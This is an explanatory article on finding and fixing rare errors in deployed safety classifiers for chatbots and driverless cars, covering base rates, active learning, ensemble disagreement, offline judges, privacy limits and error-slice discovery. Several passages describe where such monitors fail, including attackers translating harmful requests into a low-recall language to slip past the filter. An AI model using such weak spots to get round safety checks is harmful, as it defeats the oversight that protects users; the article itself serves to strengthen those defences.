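# Rare inputs that break deployed safety classifiers: finding them, choosing what data to collect, and testing the fix

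## What the tail is and why rare errors matter

A safety classifier is a program that sorts inputs into dangerous and harmless, and it is now nearly always a trained machine-learning model. Companies that run chatbots use one alongside the language model to check each exchange (a user's message and the model's reply) and block or report those that look like help with a weapon or a sign of suicidal intent. Driverless cars use a different sort, perception models that decide whether the yellow shape ahead is a school bus or a lorry. A good classifier of either sort is right almost all the time. Its errors tend to be concentrated in rare kinds of input, and some of those are the inputs where an error does the most harm. These errors are hard to fix because engineers have few examples for training or testing, and any change can damage a system that otherwise works.

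### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier gives each input a score, commonly a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely the input is to be dangerous. An engineer picks a threshold, and the system flags every input that scores above it. The system can let a harmful input through (a miss, or false negative) or flag a harmless one (a false alarm, or false positive). Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful inputs but also flags more harmless ones, so recall and precision usually move in opposite directions, as Google explains in its machine-learning material for developers.

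How bad the trade is depends on the base rate, the share of real traffic that belongs to the class the classifier must catch. Google warns against using a threshold of 0.5 for a spam filter when only 0.01% of emails are spam. Safety teams face base rates of that order. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thinking or intent, and that 0.01% indicate possible psychosis or mania. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, screening 10,000 people will probably find the one who is sick, but it will also flag about 100 who are healthy.

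### A running example

Platforms seldom publish base rates for their most sensitive categories. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), which describes a working measurement system, reports mostly relative figures because the absolute levels are confidential. The example here therefore uses invented numbers.

Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful, a base rate of 0.001%. Its classifier flags 0.05% of the harmless exchanges. That false-alarm rate is realistic for a good system. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a classifier built at Anthropic refused 0.05% of production traffic. A refusal rate includes correct refusals, but at so low a base rate the difference is tiny. Ninety of the harmful exchanges are in common languages, where the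 classifier's recall is 98%, and the other ten are in a rare language, where its recall is 40%.

| | Harmful per day | Recall | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common languages | 90 | 98% | 88.2 | 1.8 |
| Rare language | 10 | 40% | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| All | 100 | 92.2% | 92.2 | 7.8 |

Averaged over many days, a tenth of the harmful traffic causes 6 of the 7.8 daily misses, about three quarters. Perfecting the classifier in every common language would prevent fewer than two misses a day.

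None of this is visible in the headline figures. Accuracy, the share of all exchanges that the classifier gets right, is about 99.95%, but it is useless here because a classifier that never flagged anything would score 99.999%. Precision is about 1.8% because there are roughly 5,000 false alarms alongside the 92.2 correct flags, so a reviewer has to read about 55 flagged exchanges to find a harmful one. If lowering the threshold doubled the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, the classifier would flag another 5,000 harmless exchanges a day and catch at most 7.8 more harmful ones.

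Averages hide false alarms in the same way. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the predecessor of the Anthropic system, reports a false-alarm rate of 1.50% on the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05% on those in GPQA, a much harder one. A working chemist would have run into far more false alarms than most users did. Larger classifiers raised fewer false alarms on both sets at equal robustness to attack, so a bigger model may fix some rare errors without new data.

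### The head, the tail and three kinds of edge case

Statisticians use "long-tailed" to describe the distribution of a single numerical quantity. A distribution is long-tailed if, once the quantity has passed a very high level, it will almost certainly exceed that level by any fixed further amount. In symbols, P(X > x + t | X > x) approaches 1 as x grows, for every fixed t > 0. This sense of the term is used in studying extreme magnitudes, such as insurance losses.

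People who work on classifiers use the term more loosely. They rank the kinds of input by how often each occurs, then call the few common kinds the head and the many rare kinds the tail. An input in the tail need not be extreme in any way, and the cutoff between head and tail is largely a matter of choice. The important quantity is the combined share of inputs that the rare kinds make up. If 50,000 kinds of input follow Zipf's law, a common model in which the i-th most frequent kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i, the 100 most common kinds make up about 46% of all inputs. The remaining 49,900 make up the other 54% or so, though each accounts for less than one input in a thousand.

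An edge case, broadly defined, is a single unusual input or situation that the system was not prepared for. The term covers three situations that need different remedies, and regulators have disputed what should count as an edge case.

Some inputs are rare in the real world, such as a horse loose on a motorway or a question about an obscure toxin in a language with few speakers. Ordinary traffic will never supply many of these, so a developer who wants examples has to stage them, generate them, or search a very large archive.

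Other inputs are common in use and rare only in the training data. If annotators labelled mostly English text, the training set may have only a few dozen examples in a language that millions of people speak. This is a data collection problem, and it is relatively easy to fix because the deployed system receives such inputs every day.

Adversaries also seek out rare inputs. How often an attack has appeared in the past is a poor guide to how often it will appear in the future, because an attack that nobody has used before can fill the logs a day after somebody posts it on a forum. Cunningham and colleagues found that the earlier generation of their defence was vulnerable because it examined the chatbot's outputs in isolation, so they rebuilt the classifier to judge each response in the context of the whole conversation. An attacker who knows of such a weakness will use it, even if ordinary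 users rarely trigger it.

The rare language in the running example could fit any of these descriptions, and the forecast depends on which one applies. Suppose the people behind 30 of the 90 harmful exchanges in common languages learn of the weak spot and start translating their requests into the rare language. There are still 100 harmful exchanges a day and the classifier hasn't changed, but the misses rise from 7.8 to 25.2 (1.2 in the common languages and 24 in the rare one). A team that ranked the problem by last month's frequency would have ranked it too low.

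### Why more of the same data is a poor remedy

Randomly collecting more training data for a weak classifier adds few examples of rare inputs. In the running example, one exchange in a million is both harmful and in the rare language, so a random sample of a million exchanges contains one on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. Annotators would have to label about 100 million exchanges to find a hundred, and they would also find 900 harmful ones in common languages. A larger random sample does not change the rare language's share of the harmful examples, which stays at a tenth.

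Sampling only from exchanges the classifier has flagged is cheaper, but it makes the imbalance worse because it leaves out the harmful exchanges the classifier missed, which are the most useful for training. Only 4 of the 92.2 harmful exchanges the classifier catches each day are in the rare language, so that language's share of the harmful examples falls from 10% to about 4%.

### What a single rare example is worth

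If random collection yields only one example of a rare kind of input, it matters a great deal whether one example is useful. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to think that it often is. Feldman models each class as a mixture of subpopulations. The class "bird", for example, contains many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. The learning algorithm is not given the frequency of each subpopulation, and for many of them it cannot predict the right label until it has trained on an example.

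In a training set of n examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. If such a subpopulation has a frequency of around 1/n, which Feldman calls atypical, more of its members will turn up after training, so learning its label improves accuracy. Learning the label barely helps if the subpopulation is an outlier, meaning it is far rarer than 1/n. A single example isn't enough to tell the two apart. In a long-tailed mixture, the atypical subpopulations together make up too much of the data to ignore, so an algorithm must fit the outliers too to reach near-optimal accuracy. It must even fit some wrong labels, if the observed label was still the most likely one.

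Fitting a label that the rest of the data does not predict amounts to memorising it. Feldman defines the memorisation of example i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, as a difference between two probabilities:

mem(i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on all the data] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on all the data except example i]

Here h is the trained model, and the probability is over the randomness of training. If models trained on a certain rare-language request labelled it correctly 95% of the time, and models trained without it did so 40% of the time, the request's memorisation value would be 0.55.

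The theory also puts a price on failing to fit. Each singleton that the algorithm gets wrong adds, in expectation, τ₁ to its error rate, where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

and α is the frequency of a subpopulation. In words, τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it has turned up once in n draws. For a Zipf distribution with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and singletons make up about 17% of the sample. An algorithm that merely guesses on them in a two-class problem gets half wrong, which adds about 4 percentage points (0.17 × 0.5 × 0.47) to an unavoidable error of 8.5%. The result depends on the shape of the tail. Where no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n, ignoring the singletons costs almost nothing.

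Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for the effect in real image collections. They trained thousands of models on random 70% subsets of the data and compared models that had seen a given training image with those that had not. In CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, they found memorised training images that each strongly affected accuracy on at least one test image, 888 test images in all. Removing those training images and retraining lowered overall accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounted for nearly all of the overall loss. Most of these test images were affected by a single training image. The strongest pairs of training and test images were mostly near-duplicates, an accident of how the collections were made. More than 80% of the pairs had weaker effects, and the two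 images in those pairs usually looked alike but did not come from the same set of photographs.

How far this applies to a text filter is less certain. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) says it was the first to check the theory on language tasks, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) considers it unclear whether the theoretical settings generalise to more typical datasets. One reason for doubt is that Feldman's argument needs subpopulations that the learner cannot work out from the others, whereas a classifier built on a multilingual language model starts with some knowledge of the rare language. A recall of 40% is poor, but it is well above zero. Some developers instead have a model reason directly from a written policy, with no training examples of the harm. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*,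 which describes such a model, reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still perform better.

Two consequences seem to follow for repair work. First, labels in the tail need more care than labels elsewhere, because during training a mislabelled example is statistically indistinguishable from a useful example of a rare subpopulation, a point that *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, takes from Feldman. Second, the theory optimises average error, which doesn't account for how harmful each error is. In a random training set of 50,000 exchanges, a kind that occurs once in a million is an outlier in Feldman's sense, and average accuracy gives no reason to learn it. The reason has to be the harm that a miss would do, and people have to account for that harm by choosing which examples go into the training set.

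### The repair loop

Engineers make that choice as part of a cycle. OpenAI's version for sensitive conversations has five steps: define the problem, start measuring it, validate the approach with outside experts, mitigate the risks, and keep measuring.

The team first looks for the classifier's failures, both in live traffic and through red-teaming, in which people or other models deliberately try to make the system fail. It sorts the failures into slices, sets of inputs that share a nameable property such as a language or a weather condition, and looks for error slices, where the error rate is well above average. The budget won't cover fixing every error slice, so the team chooses which to fix. For those it collects or generates targeted data, often including benign twins, harmless examples built to resemble harmful ones, so that the classifier doesn't learn to flag, for example, everything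 in a rare language. After retraining, the team measures recall again on the rare inputs and checks for negative flips, inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A cautious team then runs a shadow deployment, in which the new model scores live traffic but its decisions are only logged. The team begins the next round with the failures it finds there and later in use.

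## Finding suspected errors in production traffic

In the running example, nobody knows which 7.8 of the day's 10 million exchanges are misses. Suppose the team can pay people to read 2,000 unflagged exchanges a day. If it draws them at random, it will find a rare-language miss about once every 833 days. So the team first ranks the traffic by a signal that tends to accompany errors, and reviewers read only the top of the ranking. When the reviewers' labels go back into training, this is called active learning, because the current model helps choose the examples that people label next. Each of the usual signals fails to detect some kinds of error, and several of them fail to detect the rare-language misses.

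### Low confidence

The classifier's own score costs nothing extra. If p is the estimated probability that an exchange is harmful, two standard measures express how uncertain the estimate is:

margin = |p − (1 − p)| = |2p − 1|

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A small margin or a large entropy marks an uncertain input. A score of 0.45 gives a margin of 0.10 and an entropy of 0.99 bits, while a score of 0.02 gives a margin of 0.96 and an entropy of 0.14 bits. The two measures rank inputs identically when there are two classes, but their rankings can differ when there are more, because margin compares only the top two classes and entropy includes all of them. A team whose threshold t is not 0.5 may prefer to rank inputs by |p − t|, where p is the score, because the smallest values mark the decisions that a slight change in score would reverse.

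Ranking by uncertainty finds borderline cases but misses every case where the classifier is confident and wrong. A harmful exchange that scores 0.02 sits among millions of harmless ones with similar scores, so reviewers will never reach it. Training pushes scores towards the extremes, and training mostly on English does little to correct extreme scores in other languages.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the problem in nine guard models, which are language models adapted to work as safety classifiers. They sorted predictions into M bins by confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

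ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

ECE is the expected calibration error, Bₘ is the set of predictions in bin m, and N is the number of predictions. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for users' prompts and 11.4% for chatbots' responses, and Liu and colleagues regard anything above 10% as poor. Several models made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. One of them, WildGuard, had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9% on prompts written to evade safeguards.

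Newer guard models still make errors with high confidence. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an overconfident error rate, the share of test examples that a model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest models at ranking unsafe examples, had a substantially higher rate than the paper's own model. Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, divides a model's raw output by a constant so that its probabilities match its accuracy better. But in a two-class problem this doesn't change the order of inputs by margin, so the reviewers' queue would hold the same exchanges as before.

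### Disagreement between models

A team can also train several classifiers, with different random seeds or different subsets of the data, and look for inputs on which they disagree. If k of K models flag an exchange, the entropy of the vote is the formula above with k/K in place of p. Two votes out of five give 0.97 bits, and a unanimous vote gives zero. A finer measure uses the scores themselves:

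disagreement = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σᵢ H(pᵢ)

H is the entropy, pᵢ is the score from model i, and p̄ is the average score. Two models that score an exchange 0.02 and 0.98 have a disagreement of 0.86 bits. If both score it 0.5, the disagreement is zero, although each model is maximally uncertain. The measure is therefore high for inputs that some models have failed to learn and low for inputs that are ambiguous in themselves, where another label may improve the classifier little.

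An ensemble can expose a harmful exchange that one model confidently scores as harmless, as long as another model in the ensemble scores it correctly. Models trained on the same mostly English data will often miss the same harmful exchanges in other languages. If all five models in an ensemble give such an exchange a score of 0.02, they appear to agree strongly that it is harmless.

Comparing a small classifier with a larger model from a different source makes it less likely that both make the same error. Which errors the comparison finds also depends on which traffic the larger model receives. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a two-stage system for subjects such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers with high recall select the relevant content, and a larger reasoning model, Safety Reasoner, reviews it against a written policy, sometimes after the reply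 has been sent. This saves computation and can correct false alarms. But the larger model never receives the traffic that the small classifiers don't select, so a team looking for misses has to send it a sample of that traffic too.

### Distance from the training data

Classifiers turn each input into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar inputs lie close together. An input far from all the training examples is one on which the classifier has had little practice. The nearest-neighbour version of the signal is the distance from the input's embedding z to the k-th closest training embedding:

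dₖ(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

The Mahalanobis version measures distance from the average embedding μ of each class c and takes the smallest:

M(x) = min over c of √[(z − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ꜀)]

In this formula, Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the training embeddings spread out. A given distance from a class average counts for more in directions where the training data hardly varies. The Mahalanobis distance needs little computation or storage because the team stores only the averages and one matrix, but it assumes that each class forms a single rounded cluster. Harmless chatbot traffic doesn't fit that assumption because it ranges from tax questions to poetry. Nearest-neighbour search works better on scattered data but requires searching the training set for every input.

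Neither distance depends on the classifier's confidence, so both can find harmful inputs that the classifier confidently labels harmless. But they measure novelty, and most novel inputs are harmless. They also miss errors on inputs that resemble the training data, such as a harmful request phrased like thousands of harmless ones. The choice of embedding matters particularly for the rare language. Developers often train multilingual embeddings to place translations close together, so a request in the rare language may be close to English training data that the classifier has learnt to handle, even though it cannot handle the same request in the rare language.

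### User reports and appeals

Users report some errors without being asked, but these are mostly false alarms. A chemist whose question is blocked notices at once and has a reason to appeal. Someone who asks for help with a weapon and gets it has no reason to complain, and the people it might hurt never see the exchange. If 2% of the 5,000 daily false alarms in the running example led to an appeal, the team would receive 100 appeals a day. If users reported one miss in ten, which seems high for private chats, the team would receive 0.78 reports of misses a day. A team that retrained on this feedback alone would therefore have far more evidence for flagging less than for flagging more.

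The imbalance depends on who can see the error. On a public forum, other readers can report a harmful post the filter missed, and when a driverless car misjudges a school bus, passengers and bystanders may see it happen. Appeals also need checking, because people who broke the rules file them too.

### A stronger judge after the fact

A model that re-grades a live filter's decisions later has more time than the filter, which must decide in a fraction of a second, so it can be much larger and can read a whole conversation. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe how Anthropic used such a model alongside Clio, a system that groups chatbot conversations into clusters and summarises them, to check its safety classifiers. The researchers took a random sample of conversations, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score each from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, and compared each cluster's average score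 with the share of its conversations that the classifiers flagged.

The two measures correlated at 0.71, and the clusters where they diverged pointed to errors. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit content, and they flagged only 31% of a cluster of unconstrained roleplay on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, programming questions that touched on security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

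Tamkin and colleagues tested the reliability of the judge's scores, then treated them as correct for this comparison. Other teams should be more cautious about doing the same. On a 2022 moderation test set, OpenAI reports F1 scores of 82.8% for Safety Reasoner and 79.8% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, though wrong labels may explain some of the shortfall. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found a model useful as a first judge but concluded that people still need to check its work, especially where the harm is subtle.

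Some evidence suggests that a large judge will do better than a small filter in rare languages. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that even the best safeguard it tested in Southeast Asian languages accepted a substantial portion of unsafe content. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) tested 13 recent chatbot models on harmful prompts in ten languages. For the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe replies in languages such as Swahili and Bengali was within 1% of the rate in languages such as English and Chinese. The experiment didn't test how well the models grade, but a model that can refuse a harmful request in Swahili probably understands the language well enough to be worth trying as a judge.

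### OpenAI's 2022 pipeline

OpenAI combined some of these signals in an early moderation system. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, faced base rates of 0.04% for self-harm and 0.017% for hateful threats among sampled user prompts. They drew a large random pool of production traffic, masked personal details and scored the pool with the current classifier. Three streams then selected examples for labelling:

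- a random sample, which kept part of the data in line with real traffic
- a random sample of inputs that scored above a threshold in some category
- the inputs whose scores were closest to 0.5

The team then reweighted the metadata groups in the combined selection by the square root of their counts, so a group 100 times as large as another gets only ten times the weight.

To test the method, Markov and colleagues started with a classifier trained on 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds. In each round they scored 500,000 production inputs and had people label about 2,000 of them. For comparison, they ran the same procedure but chose the inputs to label purely at random.

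| Share of the selected examples | Random selection | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | about 40% |

Across the eight categories, active learning found 10 to 22 times as much undesired content. After three rounds, the classifier had also improved more in every category, and the paper reports a performance gain of up to tenfold for rare categories.

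Those multiples count undesired content, not errors. The classifier already classifies many of the inputs above the threshold correctly, and those near 0.5 are borderline. Confident misses could enter only through the random stream. In the running example, a pool of 500,000 exchanges would contain an average of 0.3 rare-language misses before any selection, so most rounds would contain none to find, even with a perfect ranking. Only about 5% of OpenAI's training samples were in languages other than English, and the team had not yet rigorously evaluated performance on them. The team also left out diversity sampling, which spreads the selection over different kinds of input, because of the computation it requires.

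OpenAI has since replaced the classifier but kept its approach to data. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* introduced the successor in 2024 and reported a 42% improvement on an internal test of 40 languages, and 70% for low-resource languages such as Khmer and Swati. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the training data still came from a loop of de-identified traffic, active learning, expert annotation and targeted synthetic examples. Safety Reasoner is the larger change. OpenAI said in 2025 that safety reasoning had accounted for as much as 16% of total computation in some recent launches.

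### Waymo's critic

Driving logs are well suited to judging after the fact because they record what happened next. A shape that was hard to identify at 80 metres may be obvious a few seconds later. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, calls its judge the Critic. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the Critic examines the millions of miles the cars drive each week, along with tens of billions in simulation. It picks out safety problems, breaches of traffic law, clumsy turns and uncomfortable braking. Reports from riders and local communities go into the same process. Automatic labelling models then categorise the relevant data, and the company retrains its driving models and tests them in simulation.

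An earlier post, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), explains that engineers use high-quality judgements from a large "teacher" version of the Critic to train smaller "student" versions, which take little enough compute to run over the driving logs. For each flagged event, Waymo generates a better manoeuvre as training data, and the Critic checks the fix in simulation.

All this is the company's own account, and neither post reports how many problems the Critic misses or how many of its flags are wrong. The company warns in the August post that without a robust Critic the driving system risks "grading its own homework". Yet according to the 2025 post, the driving system, the simulator and the Critic all build on one underlying model, so they may share blind spots, much like the members of an ensemble trained on the same data. Reports from riders and bystanders don't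 depend on that model, so they are valuable even if they are few. Because the Critic grades driving behaviour, it may have nothing to flag if the car mistakes a school bus for a lorry but still drives correctly.

### Privacy limits on reading traffic

Chatbot users discuss their health, their work and other people, so companies restrict who may read conversations. In ordinary runs of Clio, Anthropic's system for analyzing usage, no employee sees the raw text, according to the company's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* A model first extracts attributes such as the topic and leaves out private details. The system then groups similar conversations and discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. A model writes a short summary of each remaining cluster, and another pass removes any summary that still contains private information. In a test on 19,476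 synthetic chats, Clio recovered the known topics with 94% accuracy. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of a run on 100,000 conversations at $48.81.

Summaries like these can show that a classifier under-flags a whole type of request, as with the translations of explicit content. They are poor at finding isolated cases, and Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. With a minimum cluster size of 50, the rare-language misses would take more than eight days to fill a cluster, even if Clio processed all the traffic and put every miss in the same cluster. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the size limits and the final privacy check, and it can trace results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised staff may see those results, and designated reviewers can read flagged conversations.

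In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups use Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), its tool for summarizing conversations, to study roughly 250,000 conversations each. *Enabling independent research* (Anthropic, 2026) says that a badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because no one can read the originals. When the categories reveal misuse, Anthropic passes the aggregate data to its safety staff.

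Summaries can also leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of synthetic target chats, with almost no wrong answers. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, questioned how feasible the attack would be, and described mitigations it was exploring. An outside audit of Anthropic's research programme had failed to re-identify any user, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit did not consider attackers with the abilities assumed in *CLIOPATRA*.

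Differential privacy offers a formal guarantee instead. A procedure A satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers that set the strength of the protection. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a system for summarising chatbot traffic on this basis. Google has since applied it to requests for image generation and editing, in a study whose researchers could not view individual conversations, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026). The guarantee works against a search for rare errors. The output has to be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data, so it cannot reliably reveal a miss that only one person has triggered.

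### Which signals find the rare-language misses

To compare the signals with some more invented numbers, suppose 100,000 of the 10 million daily exchanges are in the rare language. Of the six daily misses in that language, one scores just below the threshold and five score under 0.02. The offline judge catches five of the six and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless exchanges. Reviewers can still read 2,000 exchanges a day.

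| How the team picks exchanges to read | Rare-language misses found per day |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.0012 |
| Closest to the threshold | at most 1 |
| Disagreement among similar classifiers | probably no more than 1 |
| Farthest from the training data | about 0.12 |
| User reports | close to 0 |
| Flagged by the judge, all traffic | about 0.2 |
| Flagged by the judge, rare language only | 5 |

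The figure for distance assumes that the embedding puts the rare language, and nothing else, far from the training data. Reviewers then read 2,000 of the 100,000 exchanges in that language a day. This finds misses a hundred times as fast as random reading, but still only one in about eight days. The judge does little better on all traffic because it produces some 50,000 false alarms a day, and reviewers can read only 4% of what it flags. Restricted to the rare language, it flags about 505 exchanges a day, which reviewers can read in full.

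A chart of the judge's flags would not show the team which language to examine. Among exchanges that the classifier let through, the judge would flag 0.505% in the rare language and 0.500% elsewhere. The difference is five exchanges a day, well within the usual daily variation of about 22. Measuring distance from the training data could draw attention to the language. A simpler approach is to re-grade a quota of exchanges from every language, however little traffic it has, and have someone who reads the language check the judge's flags. The team would still overlook the sixth miss, which the judge also gets wrong, so it needs a separate random sample to estimate how many misses remain.

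## Grouping errors into slices

After a few weeks of reviewing, a team may have several hundred confirmed errors. To commission data to fix them, it has to give a supplier a more specific description than "more exchanges like these", such as requests for medication advice in Swahili or photographs of cyclists at night. The team therefore sorts its errors into slices and names each one. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) object to methods that return unnamed groups of errors, because developers would not know which new examples to gather. A name also makes it possible to calculate a slice's error rate, because the team can then search for all inputs with the same property, including those the classifier got right, which are missing from a list of errors.

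### What counts as an error slice

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, define the problem formally. The team has a trained model f and a set of examples, each with an input x and a correct label y. It looks for a rule g, equal to 1 for examples in the slice and 0 for the rest, such that

E[ℓ(f(x), y) | g(x, y) = 1] > E[ℓ(f(x), y)] + ε

and the slice is as coherent as possible. Here ℓ is the loss, a measure of how wrong an answer is. In the simplest case it is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, so both averages are error rates. The margin ε is how much worse than average a slice has to be. The team needs examples that the model hasn't trained on, because large networks fit their training data almost perfectly.

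Coherence is the harder condition to meet. If it weren't required, a method could return every input the classifier got wrong, which would satisfy the inequality, but the team would learn nothing new. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure coherence, and the methods differ mainly in how they try to achieve it.

The result also depends on which examples go into the averages. In the running example, the 100,000 daily exchanges in the rare language produce about 50 false alarms and 6 misses. That is an error rate of 0.056%, against 0.050% for all traffic, and the difference is too small to exceed any sensible margin. Among harmful exchanges alone, the classifier misses 60% in the rare language and 7.8% overall. A team worried about misses should therefore search its harmful examples separately, as Yu and colleagues do with toxic comments.

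### Searching over metadata

If every example has tags such as language, topic and length, a slice can be any combination of them, for instance "language = Swahili and topic = medication". The combination also serves as the slice's name. SliceFinder (2019) and SliceLine (2021) are the best-known programs that search these combinations. They compare error rates for single tags, then add more tags and rank the resulting slices.

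The number of possible slices grows quickly as attributes are combined. With 20 attributes of five values each, there are about 147,000 slices that use up to three attributes. Adding a condition never makes a slice larger, so search programs can therefore skip every narrower version of a slice that is already below the minimum size. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) also calculates an upper limit on how badly the model could perform on any part of a slice, and skips the slice if that limit is too low to matter. In one case this cut a search from about 75 minutes to under 10 seconds.

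A program that ranks slices by error rate alone will return tiny ones, where a few mistakes make a large percentage. SliceLine's score therefore takes size into account, and Siegl and colleagues do the same with an adjustable weight:

score(S) = |S|^α × [AUC(all data) − AUC(S)]

AUC is the probability that the model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, and |S| is the number of examples in the slice. Slice size has no effect when α is 0, and larger values of α favour larger slices.

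The tags themselves can be wrong, which makes a bad slice look better than it is. Suppose that only 70% of the harmful exchanges that a language identifier tags as the rare language really are in it, and that 2% of the untagged ones are too. The classifier misses 60% of harmful exchanges in the rare language and 2% elsewhere, so the team would observe a miss rate of 42.6% among tagged exchanges and 3.2% among the rest. Gannamaneni and colleagues, who use an image model to tag photographs, derive a correction:

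true error rate = [a·v − b·(1 − u)] / (u + v − 1)

where a and b are the observed error rates with and without the tag, u is the share of tagged examples that belong in the slice, and v is the share of untagged examples that don't. With a = 0.426, b = 0.0316, u = 0.70 and v = 0.98, the formula gives back 60%. It assumes that the tagger's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, and Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this isn't always so. In text, a message that mixes two languages might well confuse both.

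### Clustering errors and describing the clusters

Photographs and chat messages often have no useful tags. Spotlight and Domino, both from 2022, use embeddings instead. Spotlight searches the embedding space of the model under test for regions with many errors, and a person then works out what the examples in each region share. Domino embeds images with CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same space. It groups the images by their position in that space and by the tested model's errors on them, then matches each group to phrases from a prepared collection.

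Closeness in an embedding is a loose form of coherence, and the descriptions can be poor. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, cite one that read "a photo of setup by banana". Yu and colleagues try to secure coherence by making it part of what the search maximises:

Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn

Each weight wᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which example i belongs to the slice, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if example j is one of example i's nearest neighbours. The first sum favours examples with a high loss, and the second favours examples that are neighbours of one another. The constant λ sets the balance between the two sums, and here α caps the slice at a fixed share of the n examples.

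The researchers tried the method on CivilComments, a collection of online comments. Their classifier caught 61.2% of the toxic comments overall, but only 25.2% of those in the slice that the method found. ChatGPT compared ten comments from the slice with ten other toxic comments and described the slice, and the researchers checked the description by reading comments. The comments in the slice were mostly positive about minority groups, so the classifier had apparently learnt to treat such an attitude as a sign that a comment was harmless. A team could use that description to decide what data to collect.

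Clustering can miss isolated errors. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) clusters a driving model's errors and has two AI models discuss each image until they can explain what went wrong. The clustering step discards isolated errors as noise. That is reasonable when the aim is to find systematic errors, but an error seen only once may be the first sign of a rare slice. Yan and colleagues also warn that interpreting clusters takes experts a long time and is prone to bias.

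### Proposing attributes first

Newer methods have a language or vision-language model propose what might go wrong, then check each proposal against the data. HiBug2 works in four steps:

1. A model looks at pairs of images from the data set and lists attributes on which they differ, covering the main object, the background and the image as a whole. It also lists attributes that are likely to make the task hard.
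2. It draws up a fixed list of tags for each attribute and tags every image.
3. A search program goes through the combinations and drops any with fewer than ten images.
4. The program keeps slices where performance is at least 0.2 below the overall figure, and removes those that do better than a broader slice containing them.

Every slice has a readable name, but there are far too many slices for any team to collect data for each. Using three attributes at a time, Chen and colleagues found between 384 and 1,086 error slices for each of three models that classify bears, and 11,357 for a small model that estimates people's poses. Many of these slices must overlap.

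*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the tags with whole phrases, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", because a list of separate tags doesn't record which object is hiding which. One model writes hypotheses from general knowledge and from descriptions of the images. A second model judges whether each object fits a hypothesis, and the relative strength of "yes" and "no" in its output gives a score between 0 and 1. If a hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as the score rises, so *GH-ESD* keeps the hypothesis if the steepest local trend exceeds a set slope.

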